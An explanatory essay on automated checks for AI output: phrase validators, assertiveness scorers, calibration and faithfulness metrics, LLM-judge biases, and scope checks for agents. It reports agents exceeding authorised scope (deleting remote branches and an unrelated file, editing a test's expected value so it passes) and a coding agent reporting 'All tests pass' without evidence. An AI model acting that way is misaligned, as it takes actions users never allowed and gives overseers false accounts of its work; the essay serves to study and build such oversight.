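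The tool gives the model written principles and then runs eight coded validators on the finished analysis. One principle forbids the model from stating or implying that the analysis is complete or ready for submission to a regulator. The matching validator rejects phrases such as "complete" and "certification-ready". If any validator reports an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until someone fixes the error or an engineer records a reason for overriding it. The engineer can always read the draft in other formats, so a false alarm only causes some delay.

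A phrase list is more likely to work here than in a general chatbot, because the documents all have the same purpose and "certification-ready" has few innocent uses in them. Flagging "complete" is riskier, because a hazard analysis is largely about actions that start or stop at the wrong moment, and it should contain sentences such as "The pump stops before the dose is complete." Tetteh and colleagues don't show the pattern, so it may have exceptions for such cases. They also don't report how often the validator is right.

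Another principle requires the model to say that its analysis is not exhaustive. A natural way to do so is "This is not a complete analysis", the sentence that the four-word regex wrongly flagged. The principle suggests wording that avoids the word "complete", such as "Additional hazards may exist". As with a prescribed disclosure, the developer makes the check more reliable by limiting what the model is supposed to write.

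The tool also requires a confidence level of high, medium or low for every hazard. Code can easily check that each item has a level, but not that the wording matches it. An item marked "low" might still read "the brakes will fail".

In a separate experiment, Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the written principles changed the model's behaviour. They wrote 20 requests to provoke faults such as invented standards, skipped steps and overconfident verdicts, and scored each response from 0 to 2. The mean score was 1.03 with no principles in the prompt, 1.05 with a general list of principles for AI models, and 1.85 with the 21 principles written for this task. This large improvement reflects the instructions given to the model, not the regexes that ran afterwards. The published scores also combine overconfidence with seven other categories of fault.

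### What the tool's scanner measured

The same project also has a regex scanner, separate from the validators, that searches an analysis for words suggesting that it mentions each of 29 principles. Of these, 21 are about writing the analysis and eight are about running the tool, such as keeping a log of every model call. The scanner's results measure which principles an analysis mentions, not how well any check catches overconfidence, but they are still useful evidence about how regexes perform on long technical texts.

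Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same analyses against the definitions of the principles. The scanner and the judge agreed at a kappa of 0.39 over 270 judgements. For each of five versions of the prompt, the scanner found 12 or 13 of the 21 writing principles, while the judge found between 5 and 21. Tetteh and colleagues consider the scanner more trustworthy and list invented evidence among the known faults of LLM judges. But a fixed pattern can give consistent counts that are wrong. No safety engineer scored the analyses independently, so the kappa doesn't show whether the scanner or the judge made more mistakes.

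The eight principles about running the tool have stricter patterns, meant to avoid matching ordinary engineering text. In a test on 13 analyses of an automatic braking system that contained no AI, the scanner produced one false match. A passage about lane markings contained the words "failures were reported" and "prior to release", which matched a pattern meant for unvalidated reports.

The low rate of one false match in 13 analyses depended on which model wrote the text. In another of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's analyses of the same braking system matched an average of two of the eight strict patterns. Claude Sonnet 4's analyses of a drug-infusion pump matched 3.7 on average. Neither system contains an AI tool, so most of these matches are probably false alarms, although Tetteh and colleagues don't label them individually. A developer who tests a regex on one model's output could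 easily misjudge how precise it is.

Longer analyses also matched more patterns, though three analyses are too few to establish a trend. When the team described its own tool in 66, 227 and 490 words, the resulting analyses listed 60, 48 and 80 unsafe actions and matched 4, 3 and 8 of the strict patterns. The 227-word description led to a smaller analysis and fewer matches than the 66-word one.

Any check that looks for a phrase anywhere in a text will probably flag long texts more often than short ones. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of matching by accident, a text of ten sentences has about a 10% chance of at least one match, and a text of 100 sentences has a 63% chance. The same applies to a list of boosters, so a long, careful report may fail because it used "complete" once, while a short, reckless answer passes. Counting matches per 100 sentences reduces this problem, but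 a single outrageous guarantee can then raise the average too little to be flagged.

### Measuring assertiveness with trained models

A learned checker can skip the list and predict how assertive a reader would find the text. To compare such checkers, Ghafouri and colleagues collected 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources. These were arguments written by people and language models for a study of persuasion, comments on a Canadian newspaper's site, posts from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds, statements from science communication, and Llama 3-8B's explanations of whether political claims were true.

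Fourteen people rated how assertive the texts sounded, from 0 (hesitant) to 10 (leaving no room for doubt). They were told, for example, that "This is certainly the case" is more assertive than "This might be the case". Each rater's scores correlated with the average at between 0.50 and 0.81. People evidently share a sense of what sounds assertive, but they disagree too much for a checker to match all of them.

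Ghafouri and colleagues compared several measures. The closest to a word list was a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, which used individual hedges and boosters as its evidence. They also tested SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, in a version that an earlier team had adapted to measure certainty in science writing. They then trained that version further on their own ratings. They gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the human raters, and separately fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on examples of rated texts. They fine-tuned a small Llama model in the same way.

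They scored each measure by its mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and human scores, so large mistakes count heavily. An error of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of about one point on the ten-point scale. In the main test, they trained on four of the five sources and measured the error on the fifth, repeating this for each source. The table gives the average of the five errors and the sources with the lowest and highest errors.

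| Measure | Average error | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, earlier version | 1.71 | 0.83 (science) | 2.31 (Reddit) |
| SciBERT, trained further | 2.35 | 1.29 (Llama explanations) | 4.26 (Reddit) |
| Small Llama model, fine-tuned | 1.98 | 1.79 (Reddit) | 2.14 (science) |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.26 | 0.75 (Reddit) | 1.90 (Llama explanations) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.16 | 0.99 (newspaper comments) | 1.36 (Llama explanations) |
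| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded scores | 1.08 | 0.94 (Reddit) | 1.42 (Llama explanations) |

Ghafouri and colleagues give no figures for the random forest on this test. They show its error only in a chart for an easier test, with training and test texts from the same five sources. The fine-tuned GPT-4o with rounded scores had the lowest error on that test too. The study therefore supports the view that a trained model measures assertiveness better than a list of markers, but it doesn't show how well a list works on a new kind of text, where one would expect it to do worst.

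Most of the benefit came from using GPT-4o, not from fine-tuning it. Its average error was 1.26 with only a prompt and 1.08 with the best fine-tuning. Further training made SciBERT worse on average, with an especially large error on Reddit posts, so human ratings alone don't make a small model reliable on unfamiliar text.

The original SciBERT did best on science writing, where its error of 0.83 was lower than that of any GPT-4o version. This comparison isn't quite fair, since these texts came from SciBERT's training data. Without that source, the best GPT-4o version reduces SciBERT's average error by 44%, compared with 37% over all five sources.

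The last column of the table is the most worrying for anyone checking AI output, because all three versions of GPT-4o made their largest errors on Llama's explanations, the only source that consisted entirely of a language model's answers. The prompted version was off by about 1.4 points on a typical text. Uniformly fluent text may be harder to rate, but the study has too few sources to show whether that is the reason.

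A program can also have a small error and still be unable to tell sure-sounding texts from unsure ones. If it gave every text the average score, its error would equal the variance of the human ratings, a measure of how far they spread. That variance would be small if nearly all of a product's replies sounded about equally sure. A developer should therefore also check whether the program ranks texts in the same order as the human ratings.

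### Checking the scores against other readers

Ghafouri and colleagues did this with a new group of readers, starting from GPT-4's explanations of whether political statements were true. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each explanation, one more assertive, in the manner of a confident chief executive, and one less assertive, as if the writer didn't know the subject. In an online survey, 467 people in the United States each rated four explanations, giving 1,868 ratings. To exclude careless respondents, the team hid instructions in some explanations and asked questions about the content.

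The team compared these ratings with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.59 across all the explanations, 0.37 within the confident rewrites, 0.40 within the unaltered explanations, and 0.05 within the timid rewrites, which is indistinguishable from chance.

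The overall figure is high partly because the team made the three groups different on purpose. A scorer that could only separate timid, ordinary and confident texts would still get a respectable correlation. Texts within one group are more alike, so some drop in the correlation is normal. But developers usually have to rank replies that nobody has rewritten, so 0.40 is the more relevant figure for them. The scorer gave no useful ordering of the timid texts, so a developer could not rely on it to check whether an update had made a cautious reply slightly more cautious.

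The test may also have favoured the scorer because GPT-4o wrote the timid and confident versions and a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored them. Human raters noticed the intended differences, but the scorer may still do worse on confident wording from an unrelated model or a person.

Some of the published examples are hard to reconcile with the good overall figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a passage about climate policy that describes certain politicians as "fundamentally misinformed or deliberately misleading" scores 0.42 for assertiveness. A passage that gives four reasons why a figure for hospital costs is difficult to confirm scores 0.68. A passage asserting that "the fact remains" that Donald Trump proposed negotiating down the national debt scores 0.0. Most readers would probably put these three in a different order. Either the scorer made large mistakes or something went wrong when the team prepared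 the examples. A developer who adopts a scorer like this should read some of its extreme cases before trusting the averages.

The hospital passage also raises the question of what a text is assertive about. A model can state very firmly that nobody knows the answer. "There is no reliable evidence for this figure" would correctly get a high score for confidence, but it doesn't encourage the reader to believe the figure. "This is not a complete analysis" is similarly a flat statement about the limits of the work.

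To separate these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each explanation asserted that the political statement was true, that it was false, or neither. They compared its answers with human labels for a sample of 100 and report 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.75. Since 86.7% of 100 isn't a whole number, the comparison must have left out some of the sample. The agreement is still good for a question that no list of boosters could answer. A checker that classifies explanations this way first can distinguish a firm "nobody knows" from a firm "yes", which it must do before comparing the wording with the evidence for the claim.

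## Deciding whether the confidence is warranted

A score for assertiveness can't show by itself that a reply is overconfident. "The bridge will hold" is overconfident if nobody has inspected the bridge, and reasonable if an engineer has just tested it with twice the load. The words are the same in both cases, so a checker has to compare them with something outside the text, such as the model's internal confidence, how often the model is right, or the evidence the model had.

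### Three comparisons that can disagree

A reply is *faithful* if its wording matches the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model gives its own answer. Researchers estimate this from token probabilities (the chances the model assigns to each possible next piece of text) or from how often repeated samples agree. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual test, which is that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. A claim has *evidential warrant* if the material the model had seen supports it as strongly as the wording suggests.

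Suppose a model outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without hedging, and gives the same answer in all ten repeated samples. The reply is faithful, because its confident wording matches the model's confidence, but it is wrong. If the model is often wrong at this level of confidence, it is badly calibrated, and a checker that tests only faithfulness will pass these errors.

Suppose the model says without hedging that a local museum opened in 1931. The date is correct, but the model gives it in only six of ten samples and gives other years in the rest. A checker that compares the reply with the right answer would pass it, although the model was close to guessing and the reader couldn't tell. If about 60% of such answers are right, the same firm tone will mislead readers on the other 40%.

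A model can be sure and right without having enough evidence for its claim. Suppose a coding agent runs two of a project's five test files and reports "All tests pass." It would say the same in every sample, and the other three files would in fact pass. But the agent had no results for those three, so its evidence supported only a claim about the two files it ran.

Real data show a pattern like the Sydney case. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On a set of very hard expert questions, a small DeepSeek model's reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68 out of 1. Three estimates of its average internal confidence were similar, from 0.65 to 0.73, but it answered only 6.3% of the questions correctly. The comparison is a little unfair because the averages cover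 every step of the reasoning, and a step can be sound even when the final answer is wrong. That is unlikely to explain so large a gap, though.

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its confidence to tell which answers to trust. It lacks what *Agentic Large Language Models* calls *sensitivity*, which means having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models reported much the same confidence for right and wrong answers. The models also rated an answer more highly when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0 when the answers were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

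According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), commercial models are most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A developer who measures calibration only on easy questions could conclude that a model is too cautious and miss its overconfidence on the hard questions customers ask.

### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned faithfulness into a number. They split a reply into its assertions and give each one two scores from 0 to 1. The decisiveness *d* is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, judging only by the reply. The confidence *c* is the share of repeated samples that do not contradict it. For a reply with *n* assertions,

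faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + |d₂ − c₂| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) / n

The flat answer about the museum has a decisiveness of 1.0. Six of ten samples support it and four contradict it, so its confidence is 0.6. The gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4, and the faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "It was probably 1931", and readers took that to mean about 60%, the gap would disappear.

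The formula penalises too much hedging as heavily as too little. If the model is certain of the date but readers take its wording to mean 60%, the gap is again 0.4. A developer who wants to find only overconfidence should therefore flag only assertions where *d* is larger than *c*. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. If nine assertions have no gap and the tenth has a gap of 0.9, the reply still scores 0.91.

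As in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the numbers in the formula come from a model. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, a Google model, to extract and score each assertion and compare it with 20 further samples. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

They tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of short factual questions. To compare models fairly, they gave ten levels of confidence equal weight when averaging faithfulness. A model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the whole range. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their samples disagreed. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged when they were confident and answered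 flatly when they were not. This was an easy version of the problem, because each question had one correct answer and the replies usually contained a single assertion.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in longer explanations of political claims. The model's internal certainty correlated only weakly with how assertive its text sounded to people.

Someone outside the company that runs a model may have no cheap way to measure the model's confidence. *Jagged Judges* (2026) notes that many leading models no longer expose their raw token probabilities to customers, partly because competitors could use them to copy the model. Customers can still sample the model repeatedly, but this multiplies the cost of every answer.

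Different estimates of a model's confidence can also disagree about the same text. Gani and colleagues found that the decisiveness of whole reasoning traces had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but 0.10 with one based on resampling. A developer could therefore conclude that a model's wording reflects its confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the estimate.

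Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained further on long reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered a Llama model's decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46. The model hesitated and corrected itself more often in its text, but two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly, so a checker that counted hedges would wrongly record an improvement.

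### Whether a model's hedges have a meaning of their own

These measurements assume that a hedge means what human readers take it to mean. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. Readers would misunderstand it, but a developer who knew the pattern could convert each hedge into a probability and compare it with how often the claims are true.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They used another model to extract the hedges, and estimated the tested model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling. For each hedge, they averaged that confidence over the sentences containing it. They grouped sentences without a hedge together and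 averaged them the same way.

The table shows six of the models. The two error columns give the typical difference between a phrase's average confidence and the model's actual confidence in new sentences with that phrase. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages divided by their mean, so a low value means that different phrases stand for nearly the same confidence. "Ranking" is the correlation between the phrases' order in two datasets, where 1 means the same order.

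| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

A translation table for GPT-5 would be off by about 11 percentage points on the kind of question used to build it, and by 26 points on another kind. A table for Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more accurate, but the model's phrases translate to nearly the same probability. If their average were 0.80, a spread of 0.08 would put most of them within about six points of it. Such a table can be accurate and still be almost no help in identifying the answers the model is less confident in.

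Much of the consistency behind the high ranking scores came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and little from the choice between, say, "probably" and "possibly". When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It also fell for most of the other models, though one small Qwen model stayed at nearly 0.8.

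A prompt telling the models that they could sense their own uncertainty made the phrases even harder to tell apart; in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15. These results come from short answers, and longer texts may give a model other ways to signal doubt. But a developer who wants to infer confidence from a model's hedges would at least have to measure them again for each model and kind of task.

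### When code can score confidence

Code can avoid interpreting hedges if the developer requires the model to state a numerical probability and already knows the right answer. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one answer it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives two answers and states 90% for each. If one is right, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the other is wrong, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 50% for both.

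A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *q* and the model states *p*, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time will average 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Measures with this property are called *proper scores*. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) mentions a benchmark named ConfidenceBench that uses them to grade the probabilities stated by leading models. The Brier score can also serve as a training reward.

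A bad Brier score for one answer doesn't prove overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in ten of its 90% answers. An overconfident model can also have a good average score. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time scores 0.05, while a model that assigns 50% and is right half the time scores 0.25. Only the first model is overconfident, but it has the better (lower) score because more of its answers are right.

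A program can separate calibration from knowledge by grouping answers by stated probability and comparing that probability with each group's accuracy. If a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points in that group. If it also states 60% for another 100 answers and gets 60 right, that group has no gap. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*, here 10 points. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes it as a measure over a population of answers. This error also counts underconfidence, so a check for overconfidence has to record the direction of each gap.

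A small group of answers is unreliable evidence of calibration. A calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Given enough answers, a program can therefore detect that a model is overconfident in general, but it can't use this method to decide whether to block a particular reply.

The program must also recognise a right answer. This is easy with multiple-choice questions but harder with dates, names and rounded numbers. Strict matching can reject correct answers, as it did on CORE-Bench. The stated confidence may also not match the wording beside it. If a reply says "This is certainly the cause (confidence: 60%)", the program will score the 60%, even though the reader may remember "certainly".

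### Claims without an answer key

Much of what people ask a model has no answer that a program could look up. A manager may ask why sales fell, whether a contract clause is risky, or which of two designs customers will prefer. The last question may have an answer in a year, but that is too late for a checker that has to approve the reply today. The first two may never have an answer that everyone accepts.

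Long texts are also hard to check, even when every claim has a known answer, because confidence in the whole text differs from confidence in each claim. Suppose a report contains 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A 55% confidence in the whole report would be calibrated, but hedging every sentence that much would understate the confidence warranted in each claim. The developer therefore needs a probability for each claim, and must first decide how to divide the text into claims. "Sales fell because the new website was slow" contains the claims that sales fell, that the website was slow, and that the slowness caused the fall, but a program that splits text at full stops would treat them as one claim.

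Without an answer key, a checker can still compare a claim with the evidence the model had, if the developer saved that evidence. Code can do this when both the claim and the evidence can be counted. If the log shows results for two of five test files, a program can reject a report that enters "5" in a field for files tested. It can't easily tell whether "The change looks safe" claims more than those results support.

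Asking a model how good its evidence is may not give a reliable answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to test stated confidence before relying on it.

A trained model can compare a text with its source, though its score may depend on tone. For *Style over Substance?*, a study of how language models review scientific papers, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers to sound more or less confident without changing the findings. They then compared each version with the original using AlignScore, a trained measure of factual consistency. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the cautious score to 0.935, so the wording accounted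 for part of the drop. A developer who used such a measure to look for overclaiming might find that it penalised added caution more than added confidence. However, the comparison is uneven because the cautious versions had changed more.

### Whether an LLM judge does better

An LLM judge can assess open-ended claims using facts it learned in training. It may be able to confirm that Australia's capital is Canberra without an answer key, and it can flag that a report of falling sales doesn't establish the cause. But it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, and it has no access to that model's internal confidence. As with Ana and Ben, a judge given only "The museum opened in 1931" can't determine whether the model gives that year in every sample or in six out of ten.

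Expressions of certainty or uncertainty can also bias a judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents EMBER, a test of whether hedges and boosters change a judge's verdict on correctness. Its main part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, to which GPT-4o added common phrases of certainty or uncertainty. People checked the results. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, so it did not have to guess whether the answer was right.

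The table shows how often four of the five judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Plain answer | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers by 19 points. It also raised the share of wrong answers GPT-4o rejected from 82.1% to 88.6%, which suggests that a hedge pushed the verdict towards "incorrect" whether or not the answer was right. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. Hedging hardly affected people in a smaller test, where their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict grader might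 read that as declining to answer.

The effect can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone cut its share to 22.8%. A developer who chose a model this way would favour the one whose answers expressed less uncertainty.

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and some later judges are less affected by confident wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of replies that people had ranked, removed assertive wording from the better reply and added it to the worse one. This change made 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices wrong, compared with 10.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The figure was 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, so such training doesn't guarantee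 that a judge will be less affected.

These rates may be too low. The team kept only the 351 of 500 pairs for which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better reply after the rewriting. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the content, but probably also some in which confident wording had led Gemini to prefer the worse reply. On the other hand, some verdicts might have changed on a second reading even without the rewriting. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

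Newer models still show the bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewritten papers to six reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. They may have penalised heavy hedging more than they rewarded boosters, because the cautious rewrites changed the text more. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals, while the confident ones had 3.2 boosters, against 1.9. The reviewers couldn't repeat the experiments, so they might reasonably have treated the authors' doubts as information about the results. That defence doesn't apply to EMBER, where the judge was given the right answer.

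These studies asked judges which reply was better or whether it was correct, and the tone affected the answer. None asked whether a reply was overconfident. Judges seem more reliable when asked about the tone itself. In Gani and colleagues' work, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for the decisiveness of short texts correlated with human ratings at 0.88. A developer could therefore ask a judge separately how sure the reply sounds and whether its claim is true, removing the hedges before the second question. The removal needs care, because "The drug may cause drowsiness" can be true when "The drug causes drowsiness" is false.

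## Detecting actions outside the authorised scope

An agent that can edit files, send payments or run commands can do more than its user allowed. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The *authorised scope* of a task is the set of effects that the user's instructions and the context allow the agent to cause. A *scope violation* is an effect outside that set, so the same effect can be a violation in one task but not in another. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission checks in its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent deleted branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant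 only the copies on their own machine. If the user had named the remote branches, deleting them would have been within scope.

Instructions never list everything they permit. For example, a request to fix a bug also permits the agent to read the code around it. To account for this unstated permission, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare the agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. The judge also considers whether that user would be surprised or annoyed on reading everything the agent had changed. Both questions require judgment, and two reasonable users may well answer them differently.

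An agent can exceed its scope without causing harm, for example by tidying the spacing in a file it had no reason to open. Deleting a customer database may do great damage, but it is within scope if the owner clearly instructed the agent to do it. The judge in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* therefore separately scores how far the actions exceed the mandate and how serious the effects of those extra actions are.

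A scope violation is different from a failed task. An agent that fails to fix a bug but touches nothing else has stayed within its scope. *SNARE* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as completing the stated task and also performing unauthorised actions, so a test of the final result can pass even though the agent exceeded its scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same harmless request to tidy up, and three destroyed a file named `.env.old`.

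### One task and four actions

The usual coded check on an agent is an *allowlist*, a fixed list of permitted actions such as "edit files in `tests/`". The developer writes the list before the task, but the scope depends on the task. The list therefore usually permits some actions outside the scope and blocks some inside it.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "fix the failing date test". The project's documentation specifies day-first dates, so "03/04/2026" means 3 April. The test expects 3 April, but the date parser, the code that turns text into dates, returns 4 March. The developer's rule lets the agent create, edit or delete anything in the folders `src/` and `tests/`. It also lets the agent run two commands, `pytest`, which runs the tests, and `git diff`, which lists the changes.

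| Action | Verdict of the rule | Right verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date parser in `src/` so that it reads the day first | Allows it | Within scope | Correct |
| Change the test's expected value to 4 March | Allows it | Outside scope | False pass |
| Delete `tests/old_invoices.csv`, which has nothing to do with dates | Allows it | Outside scope | False pass |
| Run `pip install -r requirements.txt` to install a missing package that the project requires | Blocks it | Within scope | False alarm |

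Changing the expected value makes the test pass while the parser still gets dates wrong. The developer could add a rule that forbids edits to tests, but sometimes the test is the part that needs fixing. If the documentation had put the month first, 4 March would be the right answer and the test would contain the mistake. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it checks only the file's path, which is the same in both.

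A ban on deletions would protect the invoice file and barely hinder this task, but it would block an agent whose job is to remove old files. Adding `pip install` to the list of allowed commands would permit every package, including ones the project doesn't need. Adding only the exact command in the table would fix this false alarm, but the checker would still block the next necessary command.

Even the correct verdict in the first row is partly luck, because the rule would also have allowed the agent to rewrite five other functions in the parser's file.

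Users could help by stating the scope in the request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the overeager-agent benchmark, which covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code acted overeagerly in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when it did not. The survey suggests that the agent had been matching the declared scope rather than inferring the limits of the task. A simpler explanation is that the statement told the agent something it could not have worked out. Either way, a request like "fix the failing date test" doesn't state the scope, so a benchmark that always stated it would make agents look safer than they are.

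### When the action is itself a program

Agents often act by writing and running a short program. To judge such an action in advance, a checker has to work out what the program will do.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do a particular thing when it runs, such as delete a file. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any question about a program's behaviour unless the answer is the same for all programs. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", are easier to answer.

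No checker can always tell whether a script will delete a certain file. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program that deletes nothing will eventually finish. We would write a script that runs the program and then deletes the file, so the file is deleted only if the program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether such programs finish.

The theorem also applies to an LLM judge, because the judge is a program. But it only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A script with one line that deletes one named file is easy to judge. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, whereas a developer can stop a script after ten minutes. Predicting what an unfamiliar script would do in those ten minutes can still be so hard that the practical way to find out is to run it.

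A conservative rule avoids the need for exact prediction by blocking every program that it cannot show to be harmless. For example, it might allow only scripts made up of a few approved operations. This prevents false passes as long as the approved operations are harmless, but it raises false alarms on useful scripts that use any other operation.

A developer can also run the program in an isolated copy of the project and compare the files before and after. The comparison would show that the invoice file was gone, whether the agent deleted it with a command or inside a long script. But the comparison comes too late to stop an email or a payment, which the developer cannot take back, and it covers only what the developer recorded beforehand. It would also show the new expected value in the date test, but not whether the user had permitted that change. Rice's theorem limits how well a checker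 can predict an effect, but checking scope also requires deciding whether a known effect was authorised.

Allowlists run into the same problem when one entry covers a whole programming language, because that entry permits anything a program in the language can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.

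### Limits that code enforces well

Code is much better at enforcing limits that it can check by comparing an action with a stored value, such as a forbidden folder, a maximum payment or a required approval. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such limits as rules. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. The software applies the rule before the agent's action takes effect.

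In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to her son, Bob. A rule runs before every transfer and requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member. The rule can catch a transfer to a colleague also called Bob if it compares account numbers rather than names. It would not catch a transfer of $1,000 to her son, so the developer might add a second rule that requires confirmation above a fixed amount. Checking for the user's approval also works if the surrounding system, rather than the agent, records that approval.

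Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a coding agent with 750 risky requests of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two kinds of request and did not contain the fault the agent was asked to write. Without those 58 programs, the share flagged rises to 91%, which fits the team's claim of "over 90%". The team inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, for a precision of 0.83. These false alarms included all 24 flagged programs that loaded stored data with a risky function, because the data were harmless.

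They also tested a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazardous task. The rules reduced its completion rate from as much as 79%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour water only onto objects listed as safe to get wet. The list includes houseplants, so the robot can water them, but the rule stops it from emptying a mug of water over a laptop. It would also stop the robot from filling a bathtub if bathtubs were not on the list.

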